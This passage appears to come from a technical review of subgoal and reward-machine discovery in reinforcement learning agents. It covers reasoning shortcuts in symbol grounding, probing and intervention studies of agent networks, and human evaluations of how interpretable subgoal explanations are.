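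These shortcuts come from symmetries in the rules. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) describes a proposal by Takemura, Inoue and Nishino to treat two shortcuts as the same failure if a symmetry turns one into the other. A simple test for shortcuts is to swap two names in a valid assignment. According to Marconato and colleagues, if the assignment stays valid, the task has shortcuts, but a task can have shortcuts even if no such swap leaves it valid. In the task (a;b;c)∨(d;e;f), for example, swapping any two names breaks at least one of the routes, but swapping a with d, b with e and c with f all at once gives a valid assignment.

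### Counting the shortcuts that no data can remove

Some shortcuts remain only because the agent has not produced the right episodes. Umili and colleagues ask which would remain even if it had produced every possible sequence of symbols, and call these unremovable. Their algorithm finds them as follows:

1. List every map from symbols to symbols. With five symbols, there are 5⁵ = 3,125.
2. For each map, start with all sequences of one symbol.
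3. Run the task machine on each sequence and on its renamed version. If the rewards differ at any step, discard the map.
4. Otherwise, lengthen the sequences by one symbol and test again. Skip a sequence if it and its renamed version have both reached stages that the machine never leaves. Skip a new symbol if it moves neither version to another stage.
5. Stop when there is nothing left to lengthen. The remaining maps are the correct one and the unremovable shortcuts.

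The printed pseudocode discards a map when its sequences run out. This would discard the correct map too, so the paper's text is the one to follow. On eight tasks, the algorithm took about a second or less per task, while a brute-force check took 214 to 668 seconds.

The counts in the table include the correct map. Each count is the number of ways to read the symbols that the task mentions, multiplied by the number of ways to read those it does not.

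| Task, with five symbols in all | Maps that remain | Readings of symbols in the task | Readings of other symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit a and b in any order | 54 | 2 | 27 |
| Visit a, b and c in any order | 24 | 6 | 4 |
| Visit a, then b | 27 | 1 | 27 |
| Visit a, then b; also visit c | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Visit a and b; avoid c | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Visit a and b; avoid c and d | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Visit a, then b; avoid c | 4 | 1 | 4 |
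| Visit a, then b; avoid c and d | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The total number of maps is a poor guide to how reliable the names are. "Visit a, then b" has 27 maps, all of which name a and b correctly and differ only in symbols the task never uses. "Visit a, b and c in any order" has fewer maps, but only one in six names a, b and c correctly. This may be why Umili and colleagues call the counts relatively low, while Marconato and colleagues, who include Umili, call them extremely high.

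In the tasks with two forbidden items, these shortcuts can merge symbols, although Marconato and colleagues say that they only rename them. Touching either item ends the task, so a grounder can call both of them c. The counts of 8 and 4 include such cases.

For the diamond task, with "nothing here" as the fifth symbol, the same method leaves four maps. Four is the minimum, and a real robot's data may leave more because the robot cannot produce every sequence. For example, it never reaches the diamond before it has charged, so its episodes contain no failure that begins with the diamond.

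The algorithm would also run forever on a task with a cycle, such as patrolling four rooms, because some symbol always moves the machine. Recording only the pair of stages that the original and renamed sequences have reached could avoid this. The diamond machine has four stages and therefore 16 pairs. The search can stop once it has tried every symbol from each pair it can reach, because longer sequences would only revisit those pairs.

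### Naming the corridor

The other difficult case is the task r;b;g, in which LSTOC finds four key states: the three balls, and the corridor between the red ball and the other two. Xu and Fekri point out that the corridor could be named "blue".

The integer program can leave any one of the four states unnamed and give the three names to the others in order, so 4 of the 24 possible assignments remain. The table lists these four and, for each wrong one, a failed run that would contradict it.

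| State left unnamed | States named red, blue, green | Failed run that contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Red ball, blue ball, green ball | None, since this is correct |
| Blue ball | Red ball, corridor, green ball | Red ball, corridor, green ball |
| Green ball | Red ball, corridor, blue ball | Red ball, corridor, blue ball |
| Red ball | Corridor, blue ball, green ball | Corridor, blue ball, green ball |

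Xu and Fekri write that the agent cannot resolve the corridor case or symmetric branches, because its only feedback is whether each episode succeeded. They are right about symmetric branches, but that feedback is usually enough for the corridor. Suppose the agent takes the red ball, crosses the corridor and takes the green ball without touching the blue one. If "blue" meant the corridor, this run would count as red, blue, green and would succeed. It fails, so "blue" does not mean the corridor.

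Such runs should be common, since the blue and green balls are in the same room and half of the agent's moves are random. The ambiguity would be real only if the layout forced the agent to touch the blue ball before reaching the green one.

The difficulty therefore lies in the integer program. LSTOC stores its failed episodes but gives the program only the paths that complete the task. One could add each failed episode as another path and require that none of its moves enter an accepting stage. A single success wrongly recorded as a failure could then exclude the correct names, so penalizing contradictions would be safer than forbidding them.

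### Can LSTOC finish the corridor task?

As printed, LSTOC would reject the tree before choosing between the four assignments. Its restart rule, which it applies before running the integer program, rules out the tree for being one key state too deep.

It could finish only if the discovery step happened to miss the corridor. The tree would then consist of the three balls, and only the correct one of the six possible assignments would fit. But every restart collects more data, which should make the corridor harder to miss.

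One repair would be to remove unnecessary key states using a test LSTOC already has, which checks whether the agent succeeds every time it follows a path. The path red, blue, green passes this test without the corridor, because the agent has to cross the corridor anyway. If a ball is removed instead, some runs follow the shortened path and fail, so the ball has to stay. The removals should stop when the path is as short as the specification allows. Otherwise, the test would reduce the diamond task to the diamond alone, because the robot succeeds whenever it gets there.

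### Learning the labels and the machine together

The ambiguity grows when the specification is also unknown. Marconato and colleagues call the resulting mistakes joint reasoning shortcuts, because the names, the rules or both can be wrong while every prediction is right. They warn that these can vastly outnumber ordinary shortcuts, and that the learned rules may still be wrong even when labels make the names accurate. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) presents a method that learns symbols and a reward machine from raw observations, but the number of symbols is assumed to be known in its experiments.

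Shehab and colleagues describe more exactly what one can learn from how an agent acts. They look for a labelling function and a reward machine that would explain its behaviour. Their earlier paper, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), required the labelling function as input.

Their evidence is the history policy π(a|s,τ), the probability that the agent takes action a in state s after a history τ of earlier states. In the middle of the map, for example, the diamond robot heads for the charger if it has not charged, and for the board or the wheel if it has. Its square is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the stage of the task. This is their central lemma:

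If π(a|s,τ) ≠ π(a|s,τ′) for some state s and action a, then τ and τ′ lead to different stages.

They call such a pair of histories a negative example. The converse of the lemma does not hold, since an agent can act the same way in two different stages. The lemma also gives no reason to separate the board from the wheel, because the robot acts the same way after fetching either. One symbol for both would explain its behaviour as well as two.

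Shehab and colleagues turn the search into a satisfiability problem, a list of logical conditions on yes-or-no variables. The variable b(j,p,i) is 1 if symbol p moves the machine from stage i to stage j, and L(p,k) is 1 if state k has symbol p. Ordinary states share a symbol. The conditions are:

- Each combination of stage and symbol leads to exactly one next stage: Σⱼ b(j,p,i) = 1.
- Each state has exactly one symbol: Σₚ L(p,k) = 1.
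- State 1 has symbol 1, which removes some solutions that differ only in numbering.
- The two histories in every negative example end in different stages.
- Optionally, repeating a symbol has no further effect, so it doesn't matter how long the agent stays in a room.

Suppose two histories have the same length, and only one passes through the charger. If every square had the same symbol, both histories would end in the same stage. So if the pair is a negative example, at least one square must have a different symbol.

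### How long the histories have to be

Histories can be arbitrarily long, but Shehab and colleagues prove that those up to length |S|·u²ₘₐₓ are enough, where |S| is the number of states and uₘₐₓ is an upper bound on the number of stages. They run the true machine and a candidate side by side and track the agent's state, the true stage and the candidate's stage at each step. These have at most |S|·u²ₘₐₓ combinations, so in a longer history some combination must occur twice. Cutting out everything between the two occurrences shortens the history without changing where either machine ends. So if a long negative example contradicts the candidate, a short one does too.

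For a 4×4 grid and a machine with four stages, the bound is 16 × 4² = 256 steps. In the experiments, nine steps were enough, but even at that depth there were 382,000 histories and about 414 million negative examples.

### Choosing informative histories

Most of these examples are redundant, so Shehab and colleagues added an algorithm that chooses which histories to ask about:

1. Solve the problem with short histories and draw a sample of the candidate machines that remain.
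2. Generate pairs of histories that are one step longer and end in the same state.
3. For each pair, count how many candidates put the two histories in the same stage and how many put them in different stages. The smaller count is the pair's score.
4. Look up the agent's action probabilities for the 250 pairs with the highest scores. Add every pair with different probabilities as a negative example.
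5. Solve the problem again with the new examples and repeat with longer histories, until the remaining candidates differ only in their numbering.

With 200 candidates, a pair of histories that splits them 100 to 100 scores 100, while one that splits them 190 to 10 scores 10. An even split eliminates half the candidates if the agent acts differently after the two histories. If it acts the same, the pair eliminates none, because an agent can behave the same way in different stages.

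In the main test, an agent patrolled four rooms in a fixed order on a 4×4 grid. The algorithm began with histories of length 6, which left 1,152 solutions. The table compares the algorithm with using all histories up to length 9.

| | All histories | Chosen histories |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest length | 9 | 13 |
| Number of histories | 382,000 | 10,300 |
| Negative examples | 414 million | 0.292 million |
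| Memory for the examples | 24.76 GB | 0.147 GB |
| Mean total time | 7,186 seconds | 3,545 seconds |
| Solutions at the end | 36 | 36 |

The 36 solutions are the same machine with its stages and symbols numbered differently. With the first stage and the first symbol fixed, there are six ways to number the other three stages and six ways to number the other three symbols. With samples of 200 candidates, 96.6 per cent of 30 trials reached these 36 solutions by length 13, compared with 83.3 per cent with samples of 100. Choosing pairs at random still left 378 solutions on average.

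The memory saving is less useful than it looks, because the solver did not need all 414 million examples. It still recovered the correct machine when Shehab and colleagues gave it a random sample of 5,000 for each final state, or at most 80,000 for the 16 squares. The faster method does save time, but it still took almost an hour on a grid of 16 squares.

In a second task, the agent carried items between two places while avoiding a danger zone. With samples of 100 candidates, all 15 trials found the correct machine by length 12, whereas random pairs made no useful progress by length 20.

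The experiments also assume exact access to the history policy. Someone with only recordings would need to estimate it. The patrol task has 6,895 histories at length 6, so collecting 100 examples of each would take about 690,000 episodes, even if all the histories were equally common. If sampling error makes two equal probabilities look different, the resulting negative example is false and could exclude the correct machine.

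If a neural network controls the agent, one could feed it any history and read the action probabilities directly. But a network with memory rarely gives exactly the same probabilities after two different histories, even if they differ only in ways that have nothing to do with the task. Almost every pair of histories would then count as a negative example unless the method ignored small differences in probability.

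### Evidence that settles the names

Each ambiguity needs a particular kind of extra evidence, and some kinds that look useful add nothing.

| Ambiguity | Evidence that settles it | Evidence that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Board or wheel | A label for either one | A label for the charger |
| Two symmetric routes | A label for any of the six states | More successes or failures |
| Corridor or blue ball | A failed run that skips the blue ball | More successes |
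| Numbered symbols for four rooms | The names of three rooms | More action probabilities |

A label can be as simple as a person's answer to "Is this the board?" One answer is enough for the diamond task, and ten are enough for the task with 1,024 assignments if each question is about a different choice.

To find out what to ask, one could solve LSTOC's integer program, forbid the solution it returns, and solve it again. If a second solution exists, the user should ask about a state whose name differs between the two. For neural grounders, Marconato and colleagues suggest training several and looking for disagreement. If some label (3,7) as the board and others as the wheel, the training data does not determine the name. Agreement is weaker evidence that the data does determine it, because all the grounders could have learned the same shortcut.

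Labels work less well for a network that processes a whole scene at once. Marconato and colleagues note that, in the worst case, such a network needs labels for every combination of concepts. A network that processes each object separately can apply one label to the same kind of object elsewhere.

An instruction can replace a label. In Luo and colleagues' method, a demonstration that goes through (7,1) could come with the words "charge, then fetch the wheel, then take the diamond". That would identify the wheel, while "fetch the board or the wheel" would not.

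A second task helps if the two symbols play different roles in it. For example, only one of the two routes would complete "Fetch the board, then the diamond", which would identify the board. Pannacci and colleagues' 10,000 formulas work this way. The collection as a whole may be symmetric across items, but each formula names particular items, so a swap that fits one formula will usually contradict another.

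A symmetry is easy to overlook when choosing the extra task. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, a network learns to read handwritten digits from the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. They state that also training it on the products, 20 and 6, leaves only the correct reading. But the network could still read every 4 as a 5 and every 5 as a 4, because the order of the digits affects neither a sum nor a product. To rule out this swap, the network would also have to learn which digit in each pair is larger.

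## Comparing discovered subgoals with the agent's internal representations

Even a hierarchy with the right names may describe what an agent does without matching how it computes. The diamond robot's task machine has a single stage for "able to cross", no matter how the robot reached that stage. A neural network controlling the robot might keep one memory for the board and another for the wheel. Or it might remember neither and store only a list of upcoming moves. Each design could produce the same trajectories, so telling them apart requires looking inside the network.

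### Machines that imitate a network

*Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) inserts discrete elements into a trained network with a memory, so that the memory can take only a finite number of values. One can then draw the network as a finite-state machine. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) object that this procedure changes the agent, since the original acts as if it were following the machine but does not work that way internally.

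Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) point out in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that reducing such a machine to its smallest equivalent can merge states that differ in meaning. "Has the board" and "has the wheel" would become one state, because the robot does the same thing next. They instead simplify the unreduced machine in ways that keep the policy's key decision points.

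In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) build a finite-state controller that mimics a network, using samples of the network's behaviour and none of its internals. A verification tool can then calculate the controller's exact expected reward, which is generally intractable for the network. This is useful to someone who plans to deploy the controller, but the calculated reward is not guaranteed to hold for the network. Even a close imitation is no evidence that the network has the same stages as the controller.

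### Decoding and intervention

Researchers use two tests to connect a subgoal with a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from observation to action. One is decoding. A linear probe receives the activations e at one moment and predicts the current subgoal g:

p(g|e) = softmax(We)_g

W has one row of weights for each subgoal, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. If the probe predicts the subgoal well on new episodes, the activations contain information about it.

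Decoding a subgoal from the agent's activations with a probe is only weak evidence that the agent uses the information. Suppose a robot's camera shows a battery light. A probe could decode "charged" from a copy of the image inside the network, even if no later computation depended on it. Comparing the probe with one trained only on the observation helps with this problem, but not with information that merely correlates with the subgoal. If the robot always charges at around step 20, a probe could predict "charged" almost perfectly from a step counter inside the network.

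The other test is intervention, which means changing the activations and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted. If someone edits an uncharged robot's memory to "charged", it should head for the board or the wheel. A random edit of the same size is the control, since any large disturbance can change behaviour.

In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) found that the two tests can give different results. In one task, an agent had to make a sequence of symbols end in 101. Probes could decode its progress, but the agent performed poorly. Editing the activations along the decoded direction produced the predicted action in 4 to 47 per cent of cases across five training runs, compared with 4 to 7 per cent for random edits. In two of the runs, the edits did no better than random ones. They were more reliable in seven policies that Allchin had also trained to predict the state,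 where they worked in 32 to 68 per cent of cases.

Intervention can also mislead, because a flexible enough edit might produce the behaviour through a mechanism that the network never uses by itself.

### Subgoals in a sequence model

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) applied both tests to models that predict what an expert will do next. The expert has to visit coloured squares in a set order, and visiting the wrong colour ends the episode. One environment is a 7×7 grid with eight colours and four walls. In the other, a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, moves around a 4×4 arena with four colours by controlling the torque at its eight joints.

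Each environment has four subgoals. A subgoal is a single colour in the ant environment and a fixed pair of colours in the grid environment. Training tasks combine three subgoals, while test tasks combine four in the ant environment and six in the grid environment. None of the transitions between subgoals in the test tasks occur in the training tasks.

The models were a transformer for the grid and a recurrent network for the ant. They learned from recordings of observations and actions, without rewards, task descriptions or labels showing where one subgoal ended and the next began.

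In the grid model, linear probes recovered the current subgoal with about 30 per cent accuracy in the early layers and about 50 per cent around the middle. The four subgoals are equally common in the training tasks, so guessing would give about 25 per cent. Some errors are unavoidable, because an expert heading for red may take the same first steps as one heading for green. The probes gave the correct subgoal a higher probability as the expert's moves revealed more about its destination.

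For the intervention, Kobayashi and colleagues trained one controller for each subgoal. A controller is a matrix U that changes the activations between two layers:

e ← e + Ue

Here e is a list of 256 numbers. The correction Ue depends on e, so the same controller can have different effects in different situations. This is necessary because reaching blue may require a left turn from one place and a right turn from another. In the grid, U has rank 16, so it uses only 16 combinations of the 256 numbers. The ant's controllers have no such limit. The base model stayed frozen while the controllers trained on cleaner recordings with the true subgoal labels.

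Kobayashi and colleagues then switched the controllers on in the order each test task required, again using the true labels. The models had a high success rate on these longer tasks, though the paper shows it only in charts. Control worked best near the middle layer, although probes could still decode the subgoal in later layers. This is probably because the later layers translate the subgoal into individual moves, so an edit there comes too late.

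This shows that the model has learned how to reach each subgoal and that a simple edit can trigger the behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the model selects subgoals in the same way without the edit, because even a rank-16 controller has about 8,000 parameters trained to produce the right behaviour.

### Finding controllers without labels

The metacontroller is a second network that finds the controllers and the switching times without subgoal labels. At each step of a recording, it works as follows:

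1. An encoder with access to the whole recording, including the future, proposes a code z̃ₜ of eight numbers.
2. A switching unit, which has no direct access to the future, outputs a number βₜ between 0 and 1.
3. The new code is zₜ = βₜz̃ₜ + (1−βₜ)zₜ₋₁. If βₜ is near 0, the old code stays. If it is near 1, the proposal replaces it.
4. A decoder turns zₜ into a controller Uₜ, which changes the frozen model's activations as before.

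Training minimises the error in predicting the expert's actions, plus α times a penalty on the encoder's proposals. The penalty is zero when the proposals are pure noise and grows with the information they carry. The encoder needs access to future steps because an expert's first steps often don't reveal the destination. This access also lets it encode the expert's next action at every step, which the penalty discourages. While βₜ is near 0, the proposal has no effect, so it can be noise and incur no penalty. Sending one informative code for each subgoal and keeping it until the next therefore incurs a smaller penalty than sending a new one at every step.

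In the three example trajectories that Kobayashi and colleagues show from each environment, βₜ jumps to about 1 when the expert changes subgoal and otherwise stays near 0. They call the ant's segmentation "essentially perfect" but give no score for the match. For a later analysis, they judged by hand which models switched at the right times. Counting how many switches fall within a few steps of a true change, and how many true changes have no switch, would show how often the method fails.

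They also tested whether a code keeps its meaning in new situations, by collecting codes that were active when the ant reached a certain colour and using them in other layouts. Forcing such a code at step 30 raised the rate of reaching that colour from 23 to 36 per cent. For a move from colour 0 to colour 1, which never occurs in the training tasks, the rate rose from 10 to 24 per cent. The codes carry over, but most attempts still failed, perhaps partly because random sampling had made the codes noisy.

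### CompILE and the unfrozen model

Kobayashi and colleagues also used the codes to learn the test tasks from a single reward for completing the whole sequence. In this method, which they call internal reinforcement learning, they replaced the encoder with a policy that uses only past information and picks a new code whenever the switching unit signals a change. The table compares the method with four alternatives.

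| Method | Switching | Result on the test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Internal reinforcement learning, frozen base model | At subgoal changes | High success rate in both environments |
| The same, with a forced switch at every step | At every step | Some early successes, but no learning |
| Metacontroller and base model trained together | Usually once, at the start | Near zero |
| CompILE | At most four segments | Near zero |
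| Ordinary fine-tuning of the base model | None | About one success in a million attempts at first, and no learning |

These results cover 30 runs of each method and up to a million episodes. The paper divides the ant's success rate by the expert's rate of 0.7, so a score of 1 in its charts means 70 per cent of attempts succeeded.

It is hard to tell why CompILE, the older segmentation method, failed. Kobayashi and colleagues gave it the same kind of sequence model, but its segmentation network read raw observations instead of the base model's activations. Its base model also appears to have kept training after pretraining, as in the third row. The result therefore doesn't show that CompILE cut the recordings in the wrong places.

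The third row tests the frozen model more directly. A base model that is free to change can adapt to the codes, so a single code at the start might come to mean "red, then blue, then green". Such a code would predict the expert's actions well but would be useless for a new combination of colours. Jiang and colleagues warned that segmentation methods can fail in the same way, by assigning one skill to each entire trajectory.

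Kobayashi and colleagues also varied α and compared the prediction error with the amount of information in the codes. With a frozen base model, the error dropped sharply once the switches lined up with the subgoals, so a wide range of α led to this solution. With an unfrozen base model, this drop disappeared. This is good evidence that the subgoals come from what the base model learned in pretraining, since the same metacontroller did not find them when that model could change.

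However, a model that predicts an expert need not work like the expert. The ant's expert received an extra input that showed the direction of the shortest path from every square, so it could succeed by following these directions without representing the colours as subgoals. The sequence model did not receive this input and had to infer where the expert was going. If someone trained such a model on an agent's trajectories, the metacontroller would find the model's subgoals, which the agent itself might not have.

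### Planned moves in Sokoban agents

Studies of agents that play Sokoban examine the agent's own network. In this puzzle, the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 board. It can't pull boxes, so a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent whose recurrent network has three layers and runs three times before each move. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board.

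Probes were trained on the agent's activations to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either answer can be "never". The smallest probes used only the 32 activations for one square and had 160 weights, too few to solve the puzzle. They did far better than probes given the raw board.

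The decoded moves formed connected paths from boxes to targets, and these paths grew from both ends as the network ran. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps, the decoded plans became more accurate.

For the intervention, they built levels with a short and a long route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the required direction at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. Random edits used vectors of similar size.

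| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe / random | Box's route: probe / random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% / 33.7% | 56.2% / 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% / 29.8% | 72.7% / 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% / 27.8% | 80.6% / 4.1% |

The probes' vectors worked better than random vectors in every case, so the agent acts on the plans that the probes decode. Edits with random vectors still succeeded surprisingly often, though their results varied widely from one set of vectors to another.

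In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found similar plans without probes. They studied a separately trained agent with the same architecture and inspected its 96 channels, each of which holds one number for every square. They identified 59 as path channels, which are active where a box or the agent will later move in a particular direction. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut the share by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

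Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the channels to make the agent choose a different next move. Edits to the box channels worked 86.3 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent for edits based on box probes. For the agent's own movement, channel edits worked 53.2 per cent of the time and probe-based edits 20.7 per cent. They conclude that probes find a representation that is predictive but not causal, because probes also give weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. This conclusion is too strong for the box probes, since edits based on them worked almost as often as edits to the channels.

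### Routes and destinations

The plans in both papers are routes. A person can infer a subgoal, such as "put the left box on the upper target", from a chain of moves that ends at that target, but this doesn't show that the network represents the destination separately from the path. If a new wall forced a detour, most of the planned moves would change while the subgoal stayed the same. The main experiments in the two papers don't test for a representation that would also stay the same.

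The network has some of what a subgoal would need. Eight channels mostly mark the locations of targets, but they don't assign a target to a particular box. Other channels record some of the order of pushes. When two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the later push until the first is complete, and then a short-term channel takes over. This determines the order of two pushes on one square, but not which box to deliver first.

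*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence that a network represents a destination. In the network it studied, 11 channels track the location of the cheese, the goal of the maze, and changing a single activation can redirect the agent. However, the cheese is the final goal, not a subgoal. The ant's codes are closer to subgoals because the same code can lead the ant to blue in different layouts, although not reliably.

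### What agreement would look like

If a hierarchy discovered from trajectories matched the agent's computation, it would predict the results of probes and interventions. The table gives three such predictions for the diamond robot.

| What the hierarchy implies | Test inside the network | Evidence against a match |
|---|---|---|
| The robot enters a new stage at the charger | A probe for the stage changes its answer there, and beats a probe given only the observation and step number | The answer changes elsewhere, or the simpler probe does as well |
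| The board and the wheel lead to the same stage | A probe trained on episodes with the board also works on episodes with the wheel | The probe fails on the wheel episodes |
| The stage determines where the robot goes next | Editing "uncharged" to "charged" sends the robot to the board or the wheel | The edit works no better than a random one |

Running the same tests on rival hierarchies would also help. If a tree with an extra corridor state did as well as one without it, the internal evidence would not favour either.

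Discovered subgoals can differ from the agent's internal representations even when the discovery method works, because an agent can pursue things that the task does not require. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a language model agent in a grid world. The agent always fetched a key when it needed one to open a door. With the door removed, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. A method designed to find what success requires would correctly omit this key, even though the key affects the agent's choices.

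The timing of a probe also matters, because a subgoal might be easy to decode at one moment and hard at another. Arghal and colleagues could decode a rough map and plans several moves long from the model's activations before it reasoned about its move. After it reasoned, the activations held less information about the layout and more about the next action.

No published study appears to have run the full comparison on a hierarchy discovered from trajectories. The July 2026 study by Allchin comes closest, but it starts with an automaton that the researcher already knows. The agent sees a sequence of symbols and chooses about half of them, while the rest are random. It receives a reward if the automaton ends in an accepting state, which the agent never observes. Allchin then probes the network for the automaton's current state and calculates

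recovery = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. A recovery below 0.5 counts as a failure. With 50 per cent accuracy and a baseline of 25 per cent, the grid model of Kobayashi and colleagues would score only 0.33. That comparison is harsh, because an expert's destination may be unclear at first, whereas the symbols seen so far always determine the automaton's state.

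Allchin tested 153 randomly generated automata. In 103 of them, no symbol leads from two different states to the same next state, so the network must keep track of the entire sequence. One example is an automaton that records whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. The agents failed the probe test on 86 of these 103 automata and on 20 of the other 50. The same type of network could learn the states when trained on them directly, so a lack of capacity did not cause these failures.

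Agents that failed the probe test usually performed badly too. They reached 85 per cent of the best possible success rate on only 2 of the 106 automata where they failed the test, so agents rarely succeeded without representing the state. On nine other tasks where agents clearly fell short, the probe's accuracy ranged from 3 to 65 percentage points above the baseline. Some of these agents had not learned the state, while others had learned it and still chose badly, so poor performance alone does not show whether an agent has learned the state.

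The diamond machine belongs to the easier group, because reaching the charger leads to "charged" whether or not the robot had already charged. Most tasks in which a completed step stays completed also belong to this group. For these tasks, one could learn the automaton from the agent's own episodes and then apply Allchin's probes and edits to the automaton's stages.

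## What people gain from subgoal descriptions

Papers on subgoal discovery often claim that people will understand agents better, but few test this on people. Harvey and colleagues write that their hierarchies offer "a degree of transparency often lacking in RL", but their metrics compare trees with other trees and don't involve human readers. Klissarov and colleagues hope that named skills will let people follow and correct an agent, but they also warn that an abstraction can hide important details.

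"Interpretable" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The table gives a possible test of each for the diamond robot.

| Claim | Possible test |
|---|---|
| A person can read the structure | Ask whether the robot needs both the board and the wheel |
| A person can predict the agent | Show a new map and ask where the robot will go after charging |
| A person can spot its errors | Show an episode in which the robot skips the charger and ask what went wrong |
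| A person can correct it | Ask the person to stop the robot using the board, then run the robot and see what it does |

*Explanation Navigator* (2026) adds that good results on prediction or error detection do not directly show that people understood the explanation. Non-experts often infer more from an explanation than it supports.

### Reading the structure

Researchers usually assume that people can read a formula or an automaton. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people to judge whether sets of formal rules would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a grid-based game of capture-the-flag. Their average accuracy was 45 per cent. They tended to approve the rules, so they were more accurate on valid sets than on invalid ones. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, and those who already knew formal methods were especially prone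 to overconfidence.

The formula c;(b∨w);d is probably easier to check. But a person can understand each symbol in a specification and still misjudge what the specification as a whole allows.

In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) had better results with summaries of several agents working together, such as robots that rescue victims and put out fires. Their method identifies the tasks each robot completed from its rewards and state changes. It merges tasks that robots did together, draws an arrow from each task to the same robot's next one, and deletes arrows that a longer path already implies. The method learns the order of the tasks from trajectories, but it does not discover which conditions count as tasks.

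Twenty people each used these new summaries and a baseline that showed a separate graph for every robot. They answered six questions with each, such as whether one task must always come before another. On average, they got 4.25 right with the new summaries and 3.1 with the baseline, but they rated their own understanding about the same for both.

The interface converted the new diagrams into a table of who did what and a list of ordering rules, so participants did not read the diagrams themselves. It also showed the three most frequent plans. A discovered tree might need a similar translation to help people.

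### Predicting the agent

Researchers can directly test how well people predict an agent's behavior by asking them to name its next action. In *ReShap* (2026), participants see a state from an Atari game and an interpretable version of the policy, then work out which action the agent would take. Participants in a study of subgoal hierarchies could predict the next subgoal instead.

The second study by Boggess and colleagues comes close to this. Its 21 participants read short explanations of when robots do a task, why they don't do it under certain conditions, or what they do next. The explanations distinguished definite conditions from possible ones, as in "task B may need to be completed". For all three types of explanation, participants answered significantly more prediction questions correctly than they did with the baseline, by more than two standard deviations each time.

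Part of that gap probably comes from the baseline, which left out the possible conditions. Neither study had a group that got no explanation, so the results show that one description works better than another, but not how much either helps people beyond watching the robots.

In *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots*, Sakai, Miyazawa and colleagues (2021) showed people subgoals that an algorithm had extracted. The algorithm uses a learned model of the environment to simulate what happens if the agent takes a few random actions from a state and then follows its policy again. The state's importance is the share of simulations in which the agent returns to that state before reaching the goal. A subgoal is a point on the route where importance drops below a threshold. In a grid with a key and a locked door, the algorithm found the subgoals "get key", "pass through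 door" and "reach goal".

Sixty people then saw pictures of every step on a route, of the subgoals only, or of random steps. They rated the subgoals above the random steps on every question, and as more succinct than the full route. But when asked whether they could predict the route, they gave the subgoals only 3.38 on a five-point scale. This score measures how well people thought they could predict the route, since nobody had to make a prediction.

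The instructions had also told all participants that the agent must pick up the key and then go through the door, so they already knew the hierarchy. The pictures could still show where these events happened.

### Faster learning by a second agent

Sakai and colleagues also tested their subgoals on an untrained agent. It received a small extra reward for getting the key and another for passing through the door. Other agents received the same rewards at two random steps of the best route. The agent rewarded at the subgoals learned the route in significantly fewer episodes than agents whose two steps both differed from the subgoals. The difference was not significant when one of the two steps matched a subgoal.

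The researchers then varied the number of rewarded steps. Adding a first and then a second step each helped, but adding more made no significant difference. They concluded that their method extracts the minimum needed to understand how the agent reaches the goal.

That conclusion does not carry over to people. The learner gets a number when it reaches a state, and it would learn just as fast if the key were called "door" or had no name. Unlike most people, it also starts without knowing that keys open doors. A waypoint in the middle of an empty corridor could speed up its learning but be uninformative to a human reader. For the same reason, the faster learning that Harvey and colleagues and Xu and Fekri report for their own methods is limited evidence of interpretability.

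### Spotting bad advice

The strongest evidence that subgoals help people comes from Das, Kim and Chernova (2022), in *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems*. Participants ran a simulated restaurant kitchen and had to deliver several meals on time, with a computer adviser suggesting each action. The adviser gave one of three kinds of message:

- the action alone, such as "Chop the tomato";
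- the action and every later step it makes possible, as in "for the salad meal or pasta meal or veggie burger meal" (a causal-chain explanation);
- the action and its subgoal, as in "for the salad meal".

Each kind of message came from either a reliable adviser or an unreliable one, whose suggestions were wrong about 15 per cent of the time. The wrong suggestions looked sensible because they were actions for a later meal. A seventh group had no adviser. Each group had 15 people, all new to the game. After a tutorial and a practice game, they played an Italian game and an Asian game with their adviser, and a final game without it.

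Das and colleagues measured how often people followed good suggestions and avoided bad ones. They also calculated a plan cost, which is the total lateness of the meals. A meal due at time 20 and delivered at time 26 adds 6.

| Measure | Result with subgoal explanations |
|---|---|
| Following good advice | About as high as with the other two kinds of message |
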